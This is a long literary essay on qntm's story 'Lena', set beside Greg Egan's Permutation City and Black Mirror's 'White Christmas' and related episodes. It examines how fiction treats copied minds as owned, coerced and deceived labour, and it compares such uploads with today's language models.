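# qntm's "Lena" and other fiction about copied minds

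## What happens in "Lena" and what its author says it is about

"Lena" is a science fiction short story by the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm. It appeared on his website in January 2021 and takes the form of an encyclopedia article, written some decades from now, about the first human brain scan that a computer could run as a working mind. Two of the best-known earlier works about copied minds, Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) and "White Christmas", a 2014 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, dwell on what it is like to wake up as a copy. "Lena" barely describes that experience and focuses on the scan as a file and the industry that uses it.

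Such a scan is usually called an upload, or brain image. It records a person's brain in enough detail for a computer to run it as a thinking mind. The biological person who was scanned is the original. Anyone who has the file can copy it, and each running copy is a separate instance. Many instances can run at once. They all wake with the same memories, ending at the moment of the scan, and each has equal reason to think he is the man who lay down in the scanner a minute ago. They then grow different as different things happen to them. An operator can save an instance after it has lived and learned for a while, which produces a fork. Ending an instance and starting again from the earlier file is a reset, and the new instance remembers nothing of the old one's life. Subjective time is the time an instance experiences, which can pass faster or slower than time outside.

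### The story

On 1 August 2031, researchers at the University of New Mexico scan the brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate. Other teams have scanned living brains before, but this is the first image that runs without crashing. The researchers start it nine days later, and the copy reports extreme discomfort, caused by a badly configured simulation of touch. They shut it down after 7 minutes and 15 seconds because it asks them to, but nobody later in the article stops a run for that reason.

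The image is named MMAcevedo, and Acevedo becomes famous. He and the copy appear together at a press conference, and *Time* magazine names them jointly as its Persons of the Year. Human rights groups object. For the next eighteen years Acevedo tightly controls the file. Research organisations receive a little over 80 duplicates, each with his permission or that of a body he founded to manage the rights. In 2049 it emerges that people have been sharing and experimenting on the image without his permission. He goes to court to stop them and loses, and MMAcevedo becomes the most widely copied brain image in the world. Better compression helps it spread, as engineers eventually shrink the file from 974.3 pebibytes (about 1.1 million terabytes) to 6.75 tebibytes with no loss of detail, small enough to fit on a single large hard drive.

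By then a trade called workloading has grown up around uploads. Customers assign them tasks, which the article calls workloads. MMAcevedo steers vehicles, operates drones in factories, warehouses and kitchens, analyses businesses and writes reports. The living Acevedo comes to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted. He dies in 2073. In the article's present, the industry considers his image obsolete because it is old, has the wrong skills and is demanding to maintain. Customers still use it because it is free and agreeable, and everyone knows how it behaves. Between 6.5 and 10 million instances are running at any moment.

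### An article with nobody in it

The story is written in the neutral tone of a Wikipedia article, with no scenes or dialogue, under headings that would suit a page about a file format. Its imaginary editors tell people who may want to run MMAcevedo what they need to know. Those customers don't need to know whether the copy is a person, so the editors never argue the question. But they call the copy "he" when they describe how he wakes, cheerful and curious about which experiment he is in, and "it" when they discuss getting work out of the copy.

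The flat tone is most disturbing in short phrases. The editors note that in the 2040s MMAcevedo lost ground to images of other people, some of which had looser terms of distribution and some of which came from people who had been "scanned involuntarily". That must have been an abduction, or something near it, in which someone copied a human mind by force and released it for general use. The editors mention it in a sentence about licensing, as one of two reasons why a rival product was easier to obtain.

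"Duty cycle" is an engineer's term for the share of time a machine spends doing its job. MMAcevedo's is typically 99.4 per cent on suitable workloads, and hardly any other upload comes close. The reason is in the surrounding sentences. Nearly all other uploads wake disoriented and then panic, so their operators must spend computing time making them cooperate before they can work. Miguel does not panic, because he was scanned before people had learned to dread it. The percentage is therefore an indirect measure of terror, and the lower figures reflect the panic of other uploads, including those with no voice to express it.

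One of the standard procedures for securing cooperation in "Lena" is "red-washing", which qntm never defines. Encyclopedia writers leave a term unexplained when they expect readers to know it already, so the omission is horrible because everyone in this world apparently knows what red-washing is. Readers assume it means torture, and the text gives them no reason to think they are wrong.

The story's most original idea is context drift, the one technical term that the article's editors explain. It is the growing mismatch between an upload, which stays as it was on the day of the scan, and a world that keeps changing. MMAcevedo's analytical work has been getting measurably worse since the early 2060s. The file has not changed, but its knowledge of technology, politics and manners stops in 2031, and it has no intuitive grasp of the workloading industry that employs it. By 2075 its English and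 Spanish sound slightly old-fashioned, and instructors often have to reword their instructions. The editors expect the languages to change so much that MMAcevedo can eventually do only tasks that someone can explain in pictures.

The obvious way to update Miguel's knowledge is to teach him. People have tried this with languages, but most forks are exhausted or rebellious after subjective years of training. qntm also leaves readers to notice that Miguel is pleasant to work with because he does not know what happened to uploads after 2031, so bringing him up to date could make him less cooperative.

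### Where it came from

qntm drafted the story in November 2020, during National Novel Writing Month, an annual challenge to write a book's worth of fiction in thirty days, and published the finished version on 4 January 2021. Author Wars' *Lena*, a bibliographic record, lists its appearance in his self-published collection *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* (2022) and then in *The Big Book of Cyberpunk* (2023), an anthology of more than 1,100 pages from Vintage. The collection also contains a sequel, "Driver".

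The title puzzles many people because nobody in the story is called Lena. It refers to a photograph of the Swedish model Lena Forsén, part of a *Playboy* centrefold from November 1972. Engineers at the University of Southern California scanned it in 1973 because they needed a picture to test image-processing software. Other researchers asked for the scan, and it became the field's standard test image, used for decades to try out new compression methods. *Playboy* had paid Forsén for a magazine picture, but no one had asked her about its use in research. *Can data die*, an article on the photograph's later history, discusses how the image is still used without her consent. qntm draws the parallel in the story's opening line, which presents MMAcevedo as "the standard test brain image". In both cases a person agrees to one use of a file, others find it useful, and the person loses control of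 it.

In the comments under the story, qntm names other influences. One is Henrietta Lacks, the American cancer patient whose cells doctors took in 1951 without her knowledge and which laboratories have grown, shared and sold ever since. He also names two novels, Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon* (2002), where people store their minds on implants and can be tortured in simulation, and Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail* (2010), where whole societies run virtual hells for the dead. The others are his own serial novel *Ra* and software virtualisation, which means running one computer as a program inside another. Virtualisation may have shaped the prose more than any of the books did. Administrators of virtual machines boot an image, clone it, and throw the clone away when it malfunctions, and they describe this work in much the same tone as "Lena". The vocabulary would have come easily to qntm,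 whom Uri Bram introduces as a software engineer as well as a novelist in *QNTM on memes, anti-memes, and knowledge that doesn't want to be shared*.

That list does not include Greg Egan. When a reader described "Lena" as Egan fan fiction, qntm answered that it "is not fan fiction of anything". The reader's guess was natural, since Egan had been writing about copied minds since around 1990, but it was based only on that shared subject.

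### "'Lena' isn't about uploading"

A year after "Lena" was published, qntm wrote an essay objecting to how people were reading it. He argues that whether an upload is a human being, or ought to have rights, is a distraction. In his view, the story is worrying because of "appetites which, as we are all uncomfortably aware, already exist". He describes its world as a "lush, capitalist ideal" in which a business has hidden the humanity of its workforce "behind an API". An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands one program uses to request something from another, without needing any information about how the request is carried out. If people do the work behind an API, the customer sends in a task and receives a result, but doesn't see the workers' pensions, parental leave, lunch breaks or wages. In the story, the uploaded workers get none of these.

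qntm then says that this is already real, and his example is Uber. In practice, he argues, the drivers work for an algorithm and the algorithm works for the executives. He is scornful too of stories that use uploads to ask what it would be like if society treated some group as less than human. Such groups exist, he points out, and anyone can name several, so there is no need to invent a magical one.

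Some readers took this as a correction. In *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of the essay on the community site MetaFilter, one participant recalled that the site's earlier thread on the story had dealt almost entirely with hypothetical uploading, and others admitted they had missed the point. One, a literature graduate, wanted to roll their eyes at an author insisting on the correct reading. Another participant quoted qntm's January 2022 reply to that charge, that readers may have an opinion on what a thing is about, "but I do too". The novelist Charles Stross partly took the author's side. He wrote that an intended meaning may not be the most interesting one, but it deserves respect as the message the work was meant to carry. He had reason to say so, because people send him fan mail for *Accelerando*, his novel about a future in which nearly all of humanity is wiped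 out, believing that it depicts a utopia.

The essay fits the story's passages on work very well. The jobs are those of warehouse staff, drivers and junior analysts. Comfort appears only as an expense, and the editors attribute Miguel's unusually high demand for it to his privileged background, as a manager might complain about a graduate recruit. qntm also leaves out the debate over personhood, as the essay implies he should.

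Other parts of the story fit qntm's account less well. The first people to run MMAcevedo are scientists with permission, and the first wrong anyone does to Acevedo is to share his file. Like the wrongs done to Lena Forsén and Henrietta Lacks, this concerns consent over material taken from someone's body, and it need not involve an employer. The title also suggests this theme. In the essay, qntm says little about this half of the story, despite having plainly built it with care.

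The comparison with Uber also fails at one point. A driver can log off, compare notes with other drivers, join a strike, or leave and remember why. Miguel can do none of this for long, because the next instance starts from the 2031 scan and knows nothing of the one before. No interface does that to a human worker, since it requires copying and resetting a mind. The story is therefore at least partly about uploading, which satisfies a familiar desire for controllable workers more completely than existing technology does. qntm half concedes the difference when he writes of workers whom "you don't even have to pay".

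### Language models, and whether the story has dated

When qntm wrote "Lena", few people outside the field had used a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. Readers have compared the story's copied mind to these models ever since. *A Literary Analysis of "Lena" from an AI Perspective* (2023) raises the question of whether people will one day talk to old, frozen chatbots in language they consider archaic, the same problem that "Lena" calls context drift.

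The argument sharpened in February 2026, when a user called stickynotememo reposted the story on the technology forum Hacker News. The thread, *Lena by qntm (2021)*, drew more than 150 comments within a day. A commenter called matheist found the story "obsolete", arguing that in 2021 simulated humans had seemed a fantastical but not ridiculous way for a future society to get intellectual labour done at scale. Now that language models do such work, matheist wrote, simulated humans were a wrong turn and the story was "irrelevant". Several people replied that fiction is not meant to predict the future, and one said that by this standard *Romeo and Juliet* is obsolete too, because Romeo could have sent a Snapchat message.

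Better replies came from readers who thought language models had brought the story closer. Joeri observed that people who dismiss the models as obviously not people are treating them as everyone in "Lena" treats uploads, and called the story "even more relevant" for that reason. Another reader, morningsam, left the moral question open and listed practical resemblances. MMAcevedo works better if its operators lie to it, and users of GPT-4 got better answers by pretending to have no fingers. MMAcevedo's work deteriorates the longer an instance runs, as a chatbot's does when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in. MMAcevedo's knowledge also stops at a fixed date, so it becomes less useful each year, like a model asked to write code with software libraries newer than its training.

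These similarities are real. Stale knowledge is the closest, because in both cases it comes from a fixed file in a changing world. The decline over a long run is a looser match, since Miguel gets tired and then rebels, and a full context window is neither fatigue nor revolt. The objection from matheist is economically sound. If a program with no human original can write the report for less, nobody has a commercial reason to boot Miguel, so "Lena" is a poor forecast of how offices will get their reports written. But according to the essay, the story is about what people would do with a cheap and willing mind if they had one, and the objection doesn't affect that.

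### What makes a copy cheap

Suppose, then, that uploads exist. It still does not follow that they become disposable labour. Acevedo's copy exists for eighteen years before it gets loose, and during that time it is mainly a scientific celebrity. For the later state of affairs to come about, the story needs four things to be true:

1. Someone other than the copied person controls the copy.
2. Running the copy costs less than its work is worth.
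3. Whoever runs the copy can make it work.
4. When a copy fails, its operator can replace it.

qntm supplies all four, at different times and by different means. Control passes out of Acevedo's hands with the leak and the court rulings. Cost falls as computers improve and the file shrinks, and the lack of a licence fee keeps an outdated image in demand. Miguel's good mood on waking does most of the persuading that force or deception must do for other uploads. Replacement comes free with the technology, because the file from 2031 never wears out, whatever happens to the instances.

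Some of these conditions can also hold without the others. An upload that owns its own hardware might be cheap to run and easy to restart, yet not work for anyone. A docile upload that is very expensive to run would be a poor substitute for a human employee. And a mind that its operator controls completely may still refuse to work, and what happens then depends on what the operator is able and willing to do.

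## Who owns a copied mind and who pays to run it, in Greg Egan and in "Lena"

The copied minds in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), called Copies, are mostly rich people who have died. Unlike Miguel, they pay for the computers that run them. Ninety-eight per cent of Copies were made from the very old or the terminally ill, most of whom had already spent millions on ordinary medicine. The scan is the last treatment they buy, but afterwards they must keep paying for a computer for as long as they want to exist.

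### Rich Copies and poor Copies

Thomas Riemann, a German businessman who died at about eighty-five, is as safe as a Copy can be. Before his death he set up a foundation that owns the hardware he runs on, so nobody can raise the price of running him. The foundation pays its most senior lawyers almost a million a year and spends heavily on lobbying for Copies' rights. Thomas attends board meetings from a virtual Frankfurt. Six living assistants work for him in shifts, wired so that they can slow their thoughts to his speed. He has never bothered to find out where they are.

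Peer and Kate live in what Peer calls the slums. They own no hardware and rent time on the open market, the QIPS Exchange, where customers bid for computing power by the quadrillion instructions per second. Their software runs wherever the price is lowest, so a change in exchange rates can move them from Dallas to Tokyo in the middle of a conversation. In November 2050 a group of South-East Asian governments buys all the traded capacity on the planet to simulate ways of steering typhoons. It bids six hundred times the limit that Maria Deluca, a struggling freelance programmer, has set on her terminal. Thomas is unaffected, but no computer runs Peer for more than ten hours. Peer feels nothing, and finds out from a flat stretch on a graph.

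In *The Digital Hereafter*, a survey of uploading in philosophy and fiction, Vanderbeke (2024) reads this gap as a sign that Egan doubted the promise of a harmonious and equal afterlife. Vanderbeke notes that even the poor Copies were rich while they lived.

The law protects neither group. A Copy is not legally a person and cannot vote or go to court, so Thomas's power depends on his foundation's wealth and the people who run the foundation. He expects Copies to have full human rights in Europe by the early 2060s. To prepare the public, the Copies' publicists pick a few terminally ill children each year to scan and revive, and discreet backers sponsor a sitcom about working-class Copies. But Paul Durham, a salesman who visits Thomas, thinks that as rich Copies multiply, the living will confiscate their trusts, outlaw Copies worldwide and destroy the scan files.

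### The Copy who cannot leave

In the chapters where Egan sets out this economy, nobody hires a Copy out or owns one as a worker. Working-class Copies appear only in the sitcom. Copies of the dead employ living people: Thomas has his assistants and lawyers, and Kate plans to pay a human designer to hide her and Peer inside a virtual city. Vanderbeke's survey includes a case of forced mental labour, in Laxman Londhe's story "Einstein the Second", but the victim is a preserved brain rather than a copy. Its keeper makes it keep working on a unified theory of physics.

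The nearest thing to a captive worker in *Permutation City* is a Copy of Durham. In the prologue, set in June 2045, he wakes in a simulated Sydney flat. Durham needs a conscious Copy for his experiments, and this is his fifth attempt. The first four Copies shut themselves down within fifteen subjective minutes, using the "bale-out" command that every Copy's software must include. That requirement comes from an international technical standard and has nothing to do with rights. The fifth Copy finds the command, straps on a virtual parachute and pulls the lever, which comes off in his hand. According to a note in the pack, Durham had second thoughts about letting him go, could not afford another scan, and found someone to alter the software.

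Vanderbeke writes that Durham exploits his own Copy for experiments. The Copy's position is much more like Miguel's than Thomas's, because his original is alive. By the time Thomas woke, the man who had owned his money was dead. Durham's Copy wakes to find that the living Durham still has the flat, the bank account and the girlfriend, and the Copy exists only as long as Durham keeps paying. Acevedo lived for forty-two years after his scan, so his copy also woke with all of his memories but no property.

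Durham's Copy has some bargaining power because starting again would take Durham time and money. The Copy can threaten to stop cooperating, and he gets Durham to promise not to tamper with him again while he sleeps. Miguel has no such bargaining power in "Lena".

Even a working bale-out command would give a Copy limited protection, because it ends one instance but leaves the file. Durham had rerun the first four Copies hundreds of times, changing their surroundings in the hope that they would stop wanting to die. Vanderbeke argues that whoever runs the machines can switch any upload's backup on again if it is useful. The researchers in "Lena" respect Miguel's first request to stop, but decades later millions of instances are running from the same scan.

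Durham does all this to answer a question about identity, the novel's main subject. He asks the Copy to count to ten while he changes how the computer calculates the Copy's mind. At first the computer produces a full description of the Copy's brain less and less often, until ten subjective seconds pass between descriptions. Then it calculates the moments out of order, first backwards, then odd ones before even ones, and finally shuffled. The counting always feels the same to the Copy. He infers that a mind is a pattern among states, wherever and whenever they occur, and that it could therefore assemble itself from events scattered like dust through space and time. If this "dust theory" is right, a mind can go on without anyone paying for a computer, which is how Durham can offer Thomas immortality for a single fee of two million ecus (a forerunner of the euro). The evidence is shaky even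 within the novel, since Durham's medical file places him in a psychiatric ward at the time. In *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers first posted in 2007, Egan says that he takes the idea "not very seriously". He concedes that the experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state fixes the result however the computer gets there, and he argues that most universes made of dust would be far more chaotic than ours. In "Lena", qntm never asks what makes a copy the same person, and the story's fictional editors want to know how long a copy will work.

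### How long a year takes

Thomas runs seventeen times slower than a living brain, so in the roughly five years since his death he has experienced less than four months. Peer and Kate run sixty-seven times slower than a living brain. When Kate tells Peer that the designer will deliver the city in six months, he has less than three subjective days to decide whether to go with her.

MMAcevedo starts out similarly slow. In 2031 it runs at 8.3 per cent of human speed, or about one-twelfth. Later in the story, hardware can run it a hundred times faster than a living brain.

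| Upload | Speed against a living brain | One subjective year takes | Eight hours' work takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer and Kate | 67 times slower | 67 years | about 22 days |
| Thomas | 17 times slower | 17 years | nearly 6 days |
| MMAcevedo in 2031 | 12 times slower | 12 years | about 4 days |
| MMAcevedo later | 100 times faster | under 4 days | under 5 minutes |

If all 6.5 to 10 million instances that exist when the article is written ran at 100 times normal speed, together they would experience 650 million to 1 billion subjective years per calendar year.

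Computing in Egan's 2050 costs too much for an owner to profit from Thomas's work. His slowness alone would not prevent it, since an owner with a hundred reports to write could run a hundred slow copies side by side and wait a week. Running somebody else's mind is profitable when an hour of its time costs less in computing than the same hour's work would cost in wages, a comparison on which the economist Robin Hanson later based an imaginary society. In Egan's 2050 the price of computing has been rising for fifteen years, by Thomas's account, and a Copy who rents may have to bid against governments. Copies in this position can only be customers, and each one runs because somebody with money, usually the Copy itself, wants it to.

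Once running an upload costs less than the wage for the work it does, anyone who has the file can make money by running or selling it. The upload no longer needs savings to keep running, and it has no say in whether it runs.

Egan's characters expect cheap computing to free them. Thomas looks forward to a time when reviving the dead costs no more than a dose of vaccine and everyone who wants a Copy can have one. Peer tells Kate, "The cheaper we are, the less vulnerable we are." She calls this half the truth because she thinks Copies are in more danger if the outside world can ignore them, but neither of them considers that a cheap Copy might be worth stealing.

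### How Acevedo loses the file

Cheap hardware would matter much less if Acevedo could still decide who ran his brain image. At first he licenses it much as an artist might license a picture, but he can control it this way only while nobody passes the file on. When he sues over the leak, a series of American rulings establishes that he has no right to control how others use the image. The rulings remove the legal risk of running a leaked copy, so his attempt to contain the image spreads it further than the leak did.

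The courts in "Lena" consider only Acevedo's claim. No lawyer represents MMAcevedo, although *Time* had honoured it as a person eighteen years earlier. If Acevedo had won, he would have controlled his copy as Durham controls his, and the copy would have depended on him for better treatment than Durham gives. Acevedo would probably have treated it better, given that he later wants every copy deleted, but the copy would still have had no say in the matter.

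Vanderbeke predicts that the pioneers of uploading will end up at the bottom of digital society as better scans overtake them. This happens to Miguel, and the lack of a licence fee makes it worse. Customers keep finding uses for him, when they would have discarded an obsolete product they had to pay for.

*Permutation City* also raises a problem of consent. Late in the novel, Maria wakes as a Copy in a universe that Durham has created. Vanderbeke writes that Durham scanned her against her will, but according to the plot summary in EBSCO's *Permutation City by Greg Egan*, he persuaded her to become a Copy. Either way, she is frightened of what he could do to her now: "if he controlled this environment, she was powerless." Agreeing to the scan would not have removed that danger, just as Acevedo's agreement to his own scan did not protect him in "Lena".

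### Would a society not call this slavery?

Many readers will doubt that a modern country would allow workloading. Copying a man without permission and making the copy work without pay looks like slavery on any ordinary definition, and every country has outlawed slavery. The world of "Lena" also has time to act, since human rights groups object as soon as the first image exists and legislators have eighteen years before it spreads out of control.

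In "Lena", only some countries have bans, so the industry would survive in the others. A customer can send a task abroad as easily as to a local server, and a courier could carry the compressed image in a coat pocket. A ban can free the uploads on servers in the country that passes it, but not instances of the same man in a neighboring country.

It is harder to explain why any rich country would hold out against protecting uploads. Joeri's comparison with chatbots suggests that people will not think of an upload as a slave if they are sure it is a mere program. qntm's essay also implies that societies that already mistreat people whose humanity no one doubts are unlikely to treat uploads better.

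Egan had imagined a copied mind that the law fails to protect. In his novel, a Boston neurosurgeon, John Vines, runs the first fully conscious Copy in 2024, using a scan of himself. No regulation stops him, because ethics committees look after humans and animals, and a Copy counts as neither. The Copy says it is like being buried alive and asks to get out. Vines shuts it down, then repeats the demonstration several times, reasoning that an identical run cannot cause more distress.

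Vanderbeke gives a more respectable motive for withholding rights. If copies could vote, rich people could flood an election with duplicates of themselves and delete them afterwards. That is a good reason to deny uploads the vote, but a poor reason to deny them other rights. Laws against cruelty protect animals even though animals can't vote, and a parliament could forbid workloading without giving Miguel the vote.

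The objection therefore still has some force. qntm reports the political outcome but says very little about how it came about, so readers have to take it on trust that so much fame and protest produced so little law. But the story does not need every government to fail, only a few permissive countries with good network connections.

A ban would also mean very different things to the two sets of uploads. In Egan's *Permutation City*, Durham tries to frighten Thomas by suggesting that governments might hunt down every scan file. In "Lena", the living Acevedo would like someone to hunt down and delete every copy of his.

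### Egan's second thoughts

In the same answers to readers, Egan says his main regret about *Permutation City* is that he treated the idea of the Autoverse uncritically. The Autoverse is an artificial universe with simplified physics, where intelligent creatures eventually evolve from a seed that Maria designs. Egan writes that anyone who really did this would be "utterly morally bankrupt", because billions of sentient beings would have to struggle and die along the way. He argues that nobody has the right to inflict this on others just because our own ancestors went through it. He applies the same judgement to anyone who might try to reach artificial intelligence by breeding sentient programs and killing the failures. He does not extend this regret to the treatment of Copies. Still, he had come to hold the maker of a simulated world responsible for the suffering inside it, and his later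 fiction about copied minds deals much more with the people who make them.

In *Zendegi* (2010), a dying father in Tehran wants a software stand-in to help bring up his son inside a virtual-reality game. The engineers cannot copy his whole mind, so they adjust a generic model, averaged from scans of many brains, until it responds as he does. Like Durham's Copy, the stand-in exists to do a job for someone else, and it is also only part of a person. Activists in the novel object to software with human traits but no human rights. The book ends with the thought that anyone who wants to make such software human should make it whole.

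"Bit Players" (2014) comes closest to "Lena". A woman named Sagreda wakes in a cave, in a world where gravity pulls sideways, and works out from the bad physics that she is a minor character in a cheap online game. The company that owns the game built its characters from the brain scans of people who had donated them to research and have since died. Like Acevedo, the donors had no idea what work their scans would be made to do, and computing has become cheap enough to use a conscious mind for a bit part. Egan continued Sagreda's story in "3-adica" (2018) and "Instantiation" (2019), in which she and her companions move from game to game, looking for a way off the company's computers. They can plan an escape because they remember previous days and can talk to one another, but they have to keep playing their parts because a character who stops performing for the customers risks deletion.

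## How a copied mind is made to work, in Black Mirror and in "Lena"

Egan's Sagreda and her companions stay in character because they fear deletion. The copies in *Black Mirror*, Charlie Brooker's anthology series about technology, mostly fear that nobody will ever switch them off. In "White Christmas" (2014), the characters call a copied mind a cookie and keep it in an egg-shaped device that fits on a kitchen counter. Two of the episode's three stories are about cookies, and in each, somebody wants something that the copy doesn't want to give.

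### Greta's toast

Brooker had been considering a comic idea about a person who puts a consciousness into a toaster, which then falls in love with them. He eventually realised the idea was a nightmare, and it became the story of Greta, a busy and fussy professional. She pays a company, Smartelligence, to copy her mind so the copy can run her house, because nobody else knows exactly how she likes her toast.

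The copy wakes up believing that she is Greta and that the surgery has gone wrong. Matt Trent, whose job is to prepare new cookies for service, explains what she is. To prove it, he asks her to blow in his face, but she can't because she has no breath. When she screams, he turns down the volume. He then gives her a simulated body and a white room, empty except for a control panel, and tells her that operating the panel is now her job.

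She refuses, so Matt speeds up her subjective time. Three weeks pass for her in a few seconds, according to Black Mirror Wiki's *White Christmas*, and she spends them awake with nothing to do. She refuses again, and he gives her six months. He is eating the same piece of toast throughout, as an essay on TV Obsessive points out. When he comes back she is desperate for any task, and the next morning she is at the panel, running the real Greta's house.

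Matt makes her work by leaving her nothing else to do, until housework comes as a relief. He causes her no physical pain. Reactor's *Black Mirror White Christmas Review* describes him as "gentle yet firm", and he is certain from the start that he will win.

### Joe's confession

In the episode's frame story, the police are holding a man named Joe Potter and use deception to get a confession from his cookie. They have sent Matt into a simulation to draw it out, in return for Matt's own release. Matt and the cookie have shared a simulated snowbound cabin for five years and hardly spoken. On Christmas Day, Matt tells stories about his past and coaxes the cookie into telling Joe's. The cookie admits that Joe beat his former fiancée's father to death with a snow globe and left a little girl alone in the house. She went out to look for help and froze to death.

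The officers have no further use for the copy after that. One of them sets the copy's subjective time to 1,000 years a minute and leaves him in the cabin, where Wizzard's "I Wish It Could Be Christmas Everyday" plays on a radio that reappears each time he smashes it. At that rate he lives through 1.44 million years in a day, nearly five times as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. The episode doesn't address what would be left of a human mind after the first few centuries.

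### Cooperation in "Lena"

Most uploads in "Lena" start out in a panic, much like Greta's copy. Besides red-washing, their operators can use blue-washing or the Objective Statement Protocols, which qntm also leaves unexplained. He does say that operators fast-forward uploads through the process, as Matt does with Greta's copy.

In the episode, Matt turns a dial to make six months pass for a copy, and nobody worries about the price. In "Lena", by contrast, a computer has to calculate every subjective hour. On hardware that runs an upload a hundred times faster than a living brain, Greta's six months would take almost two days, and Joe's 1.44 million years would take 14,400 years. Operators in "Lena" therefore have a commercial reason to use no more coercion than the work requires.

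In "Lena", MMAcevedo needs no coercion, at least at first. He wakes in a good mood, asks how much time has passed and asks to speak to his original. According to the story, some fiction had already described the dangers of uploading accurately by the time of the scan, but Acevedo had not come across it. If he had watched "White Christmas", he might have woken up terrified, as the other uploads did.

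His operators lie to him to preserve this mood, and they have refined the lies by trial and error since the mid-2030s. They tell him it is the second quarter of 2033. If they say 2031 or 2032, he becomes suspicious because the simulation around him is too good. A date in the 2040s or later prompts complicated questions about what has happened to the world, and a date after 2100 makes him sceptical or alarmed. If he thinks it is 2033, he can believe he is working in the exciting early years of a new science, as he hoped to when he agreed to the scan.

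The operators also have to explain why Miguel's original has not come to meet him. They say the living Acevedo is overworked because the research is going so well, and that this is the first session he has missed. Miguel, as a scientist, finds this easy to accept. For tasks that require him to know the true date, the operators give him a short, largely invented history of the world and of Acevedo's life. In it, Acevedo is enjoying a productive retirement, because Miguel becomes withdrawn and reluctant to work if he learns that his original is dead. The invented life presumably also leaves out Acevedo's wish to have every copy deleted.

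Miguel's case is more disturbing than that of Greta's copy, even though he suffers much less. Greta's copy refuses to work, and Matt has to hear her refuse before he breaks her. Her refusal makes it obvious that there is somebody inside the egg, and it might give a more decent technician a reason to quit. Miguel sincerely agrees to work. His operators exploit his curiosity and his trust in his colleagues, which are the most likeable things about him, and they would lose his cooperation if they treated him as a colleague and told him the truth.

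His friendliness does not protect him from force either. On menial tasks, his work gets worse after 200 to 300 subjective hours, and he revolts within about another hundred. The editors note that he responds to "red motivation", though poorly, which implies that someone has tried it.

"White Christmas" shows the copy's face when the six months are over, and it gives the viewer a particular man to blame, Matt, whom Jon Hamm plays with great charm. "Lena" has no such character, and readers have to infer from a few sentences of practical advice that somebody told Miguel many other dates before settling on 2033, and each time watched him become suspicious or frightened, shut him down and made a note of it.

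Joe's copy is more like Miguel than Greta's is in one respect, because he too cooperates with a friendly person who has lied to him about where he is. But Joe's copy learns the truth, and the police then punish him for the sake of punishment, whereas nobody in "Lena" seems to dislike Miguel.

### Is Greta's copy a worker?

These contrasts look weaker if Greta's copy is a worker too. Rinaldi (2024) argues in *Visions of Dystopia*, a doctoral thesis on labour in science fiction, that the copy represents the modern employee. Rinaldi draws on Italian Marxist thinkers, especially Franco Berardi, who hold that companies now profit from people's attention, feelings and opinions as well as their physical effort. In hospital, Greta hesitates to complain about the toast in case she annoys the nurse, but once she is copied, Smartelligence profits from her fussiness by making it a selling point. Rinaldi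 compares this to websites that make money from their users' likes and to smart speakers that learn their owners' habits. The copy is also permanently on call and has no life outside her job.

When the copy asks Matt why he is doing this to her, he answers that she did it to herself. Rinaldi reads this as the position of overworked professionals who embrace efficiency and end up serving it. The reading is persuasive about Greta, who frets about her inbox and her portfolio even on the day of her operation, but less so about the copy. An overworked professional at least earns a salary, while the copy gets nothing for making Greta's toast.

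"Mind Crimes", an essay on the website Sci-fi Interfaces, takes Greta's copy literally and argues that her suffering is real because she is a copy of a conscious person, with that person's memories and capacity to suffer. Other programs might only imitate distress, like Janet, the artificial assistant in the comedy *The Good Place*, who begs for her life as a safety feature whenever someone approaches her reboot button. On this view, dismissing Greta's copy as "just code" is no better than dismissing a human victim as "just atoms". The argument assumes that copying a brain also copies its consciousness, which many philosophers would dispute, but it is clearly true in the episode.

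The two critics disagree about how much the real Greta knows. Rinaldi thinks she doesn't know the copy is suffering. Sci-fi Interfaces replies that Smartelligence could not keep that secret across thousands of homes, because a cookie would eventually signal to somebody through the lights or the choice of music. It adds that the police obviously know what they are doing to Joe. The point about secrecy is good, but what the police know proves little about ordinary customers. Greta could also know that the egg contains a copy of her and never ask what its days are like. Smartelligence makes that easy by using bland terms such as "time adjustment" and cheerful cartoon animations on its controls. The essay compares this to a clothes shop whose music and neat displays hide the conditions in which people made the clothes. qntm's API similarly hides workers from customers.

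The essay also points to a remark by Matt that makes Smartelligence much more like the industry in "Lena". If he leaves a copy in the empty room for too long and she loses her mind, the company sells her to the games industry as "cannon fodder for some war thing", so a customer's copy can end up with a buyer the customer has never met. Matt, too, follows a routine he has used on other copies. If qntm had followed one operator through a shift, "Lena" might have looked much like "White Christmas".

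The two stories differ greatly in scale. Greta's copy is useful mainly to one household, and Sci-fi Interfaces doubts that she would be useful there for long. The real Greta's tastes will change, while the copy's memory of eating toast will fade to just a temperature and a cooking time. The copy has also spent months in solitary confinement and no longer eats or sleeps, so she is not much like her owner any more. Once she is outdated, she will probably be sent to the war game. Her growing mismatch with the real Greta resembles context drift in "Lena", except that Miguel's file stays the same. An outdated Miguel can still operate a warehouse drone for a stranger, and millions of copies of him can do so at once.

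The essay raises the question of why Smartelligence leaves a copy's need for stimulation if it can remove her need for sleep. One possible answer is that Matt would otherwise have no way to threaten her, since a copy who didn't mind an empty room could keep refusing to do chores such as making toast.

### Daly, Clayton and Ashley

*Black Mirror* has returned to captive copies several times. In "USS Callister" (2017), Robert Daly, a programmer at a games company, copies his colleagues and traps the copies in a private version of its game, *Infinity*, where he makes them play the crew of a spaceship from his favourite television series. According to TV Tropes, he turns copies that misbehave badly enough into huge insect-like creatures and abandons them on empty planets. The copy of his business partner, James Walton, gives in only after Daly copies Walton's young son and throws the boy out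 of an airlock. Daly can repeat the threat as often as he likes, because he can bring the boy back each time. He does all this for his own amusement, not for money.

In "Black Museum", from the same year, a showman named Rolo Haynes persuades a condemned prisoner, Clayton Leigh, to sign over the rights to his digital self. After the execution, Haynes puts the copy on display for visitors to electrocute. Each visitor takes home a souvenir containing another copy of Clayton in permanent agony. Haynes can sell the same man many times, and he doesn't need Clayton's cooperation because he is selling his pain.

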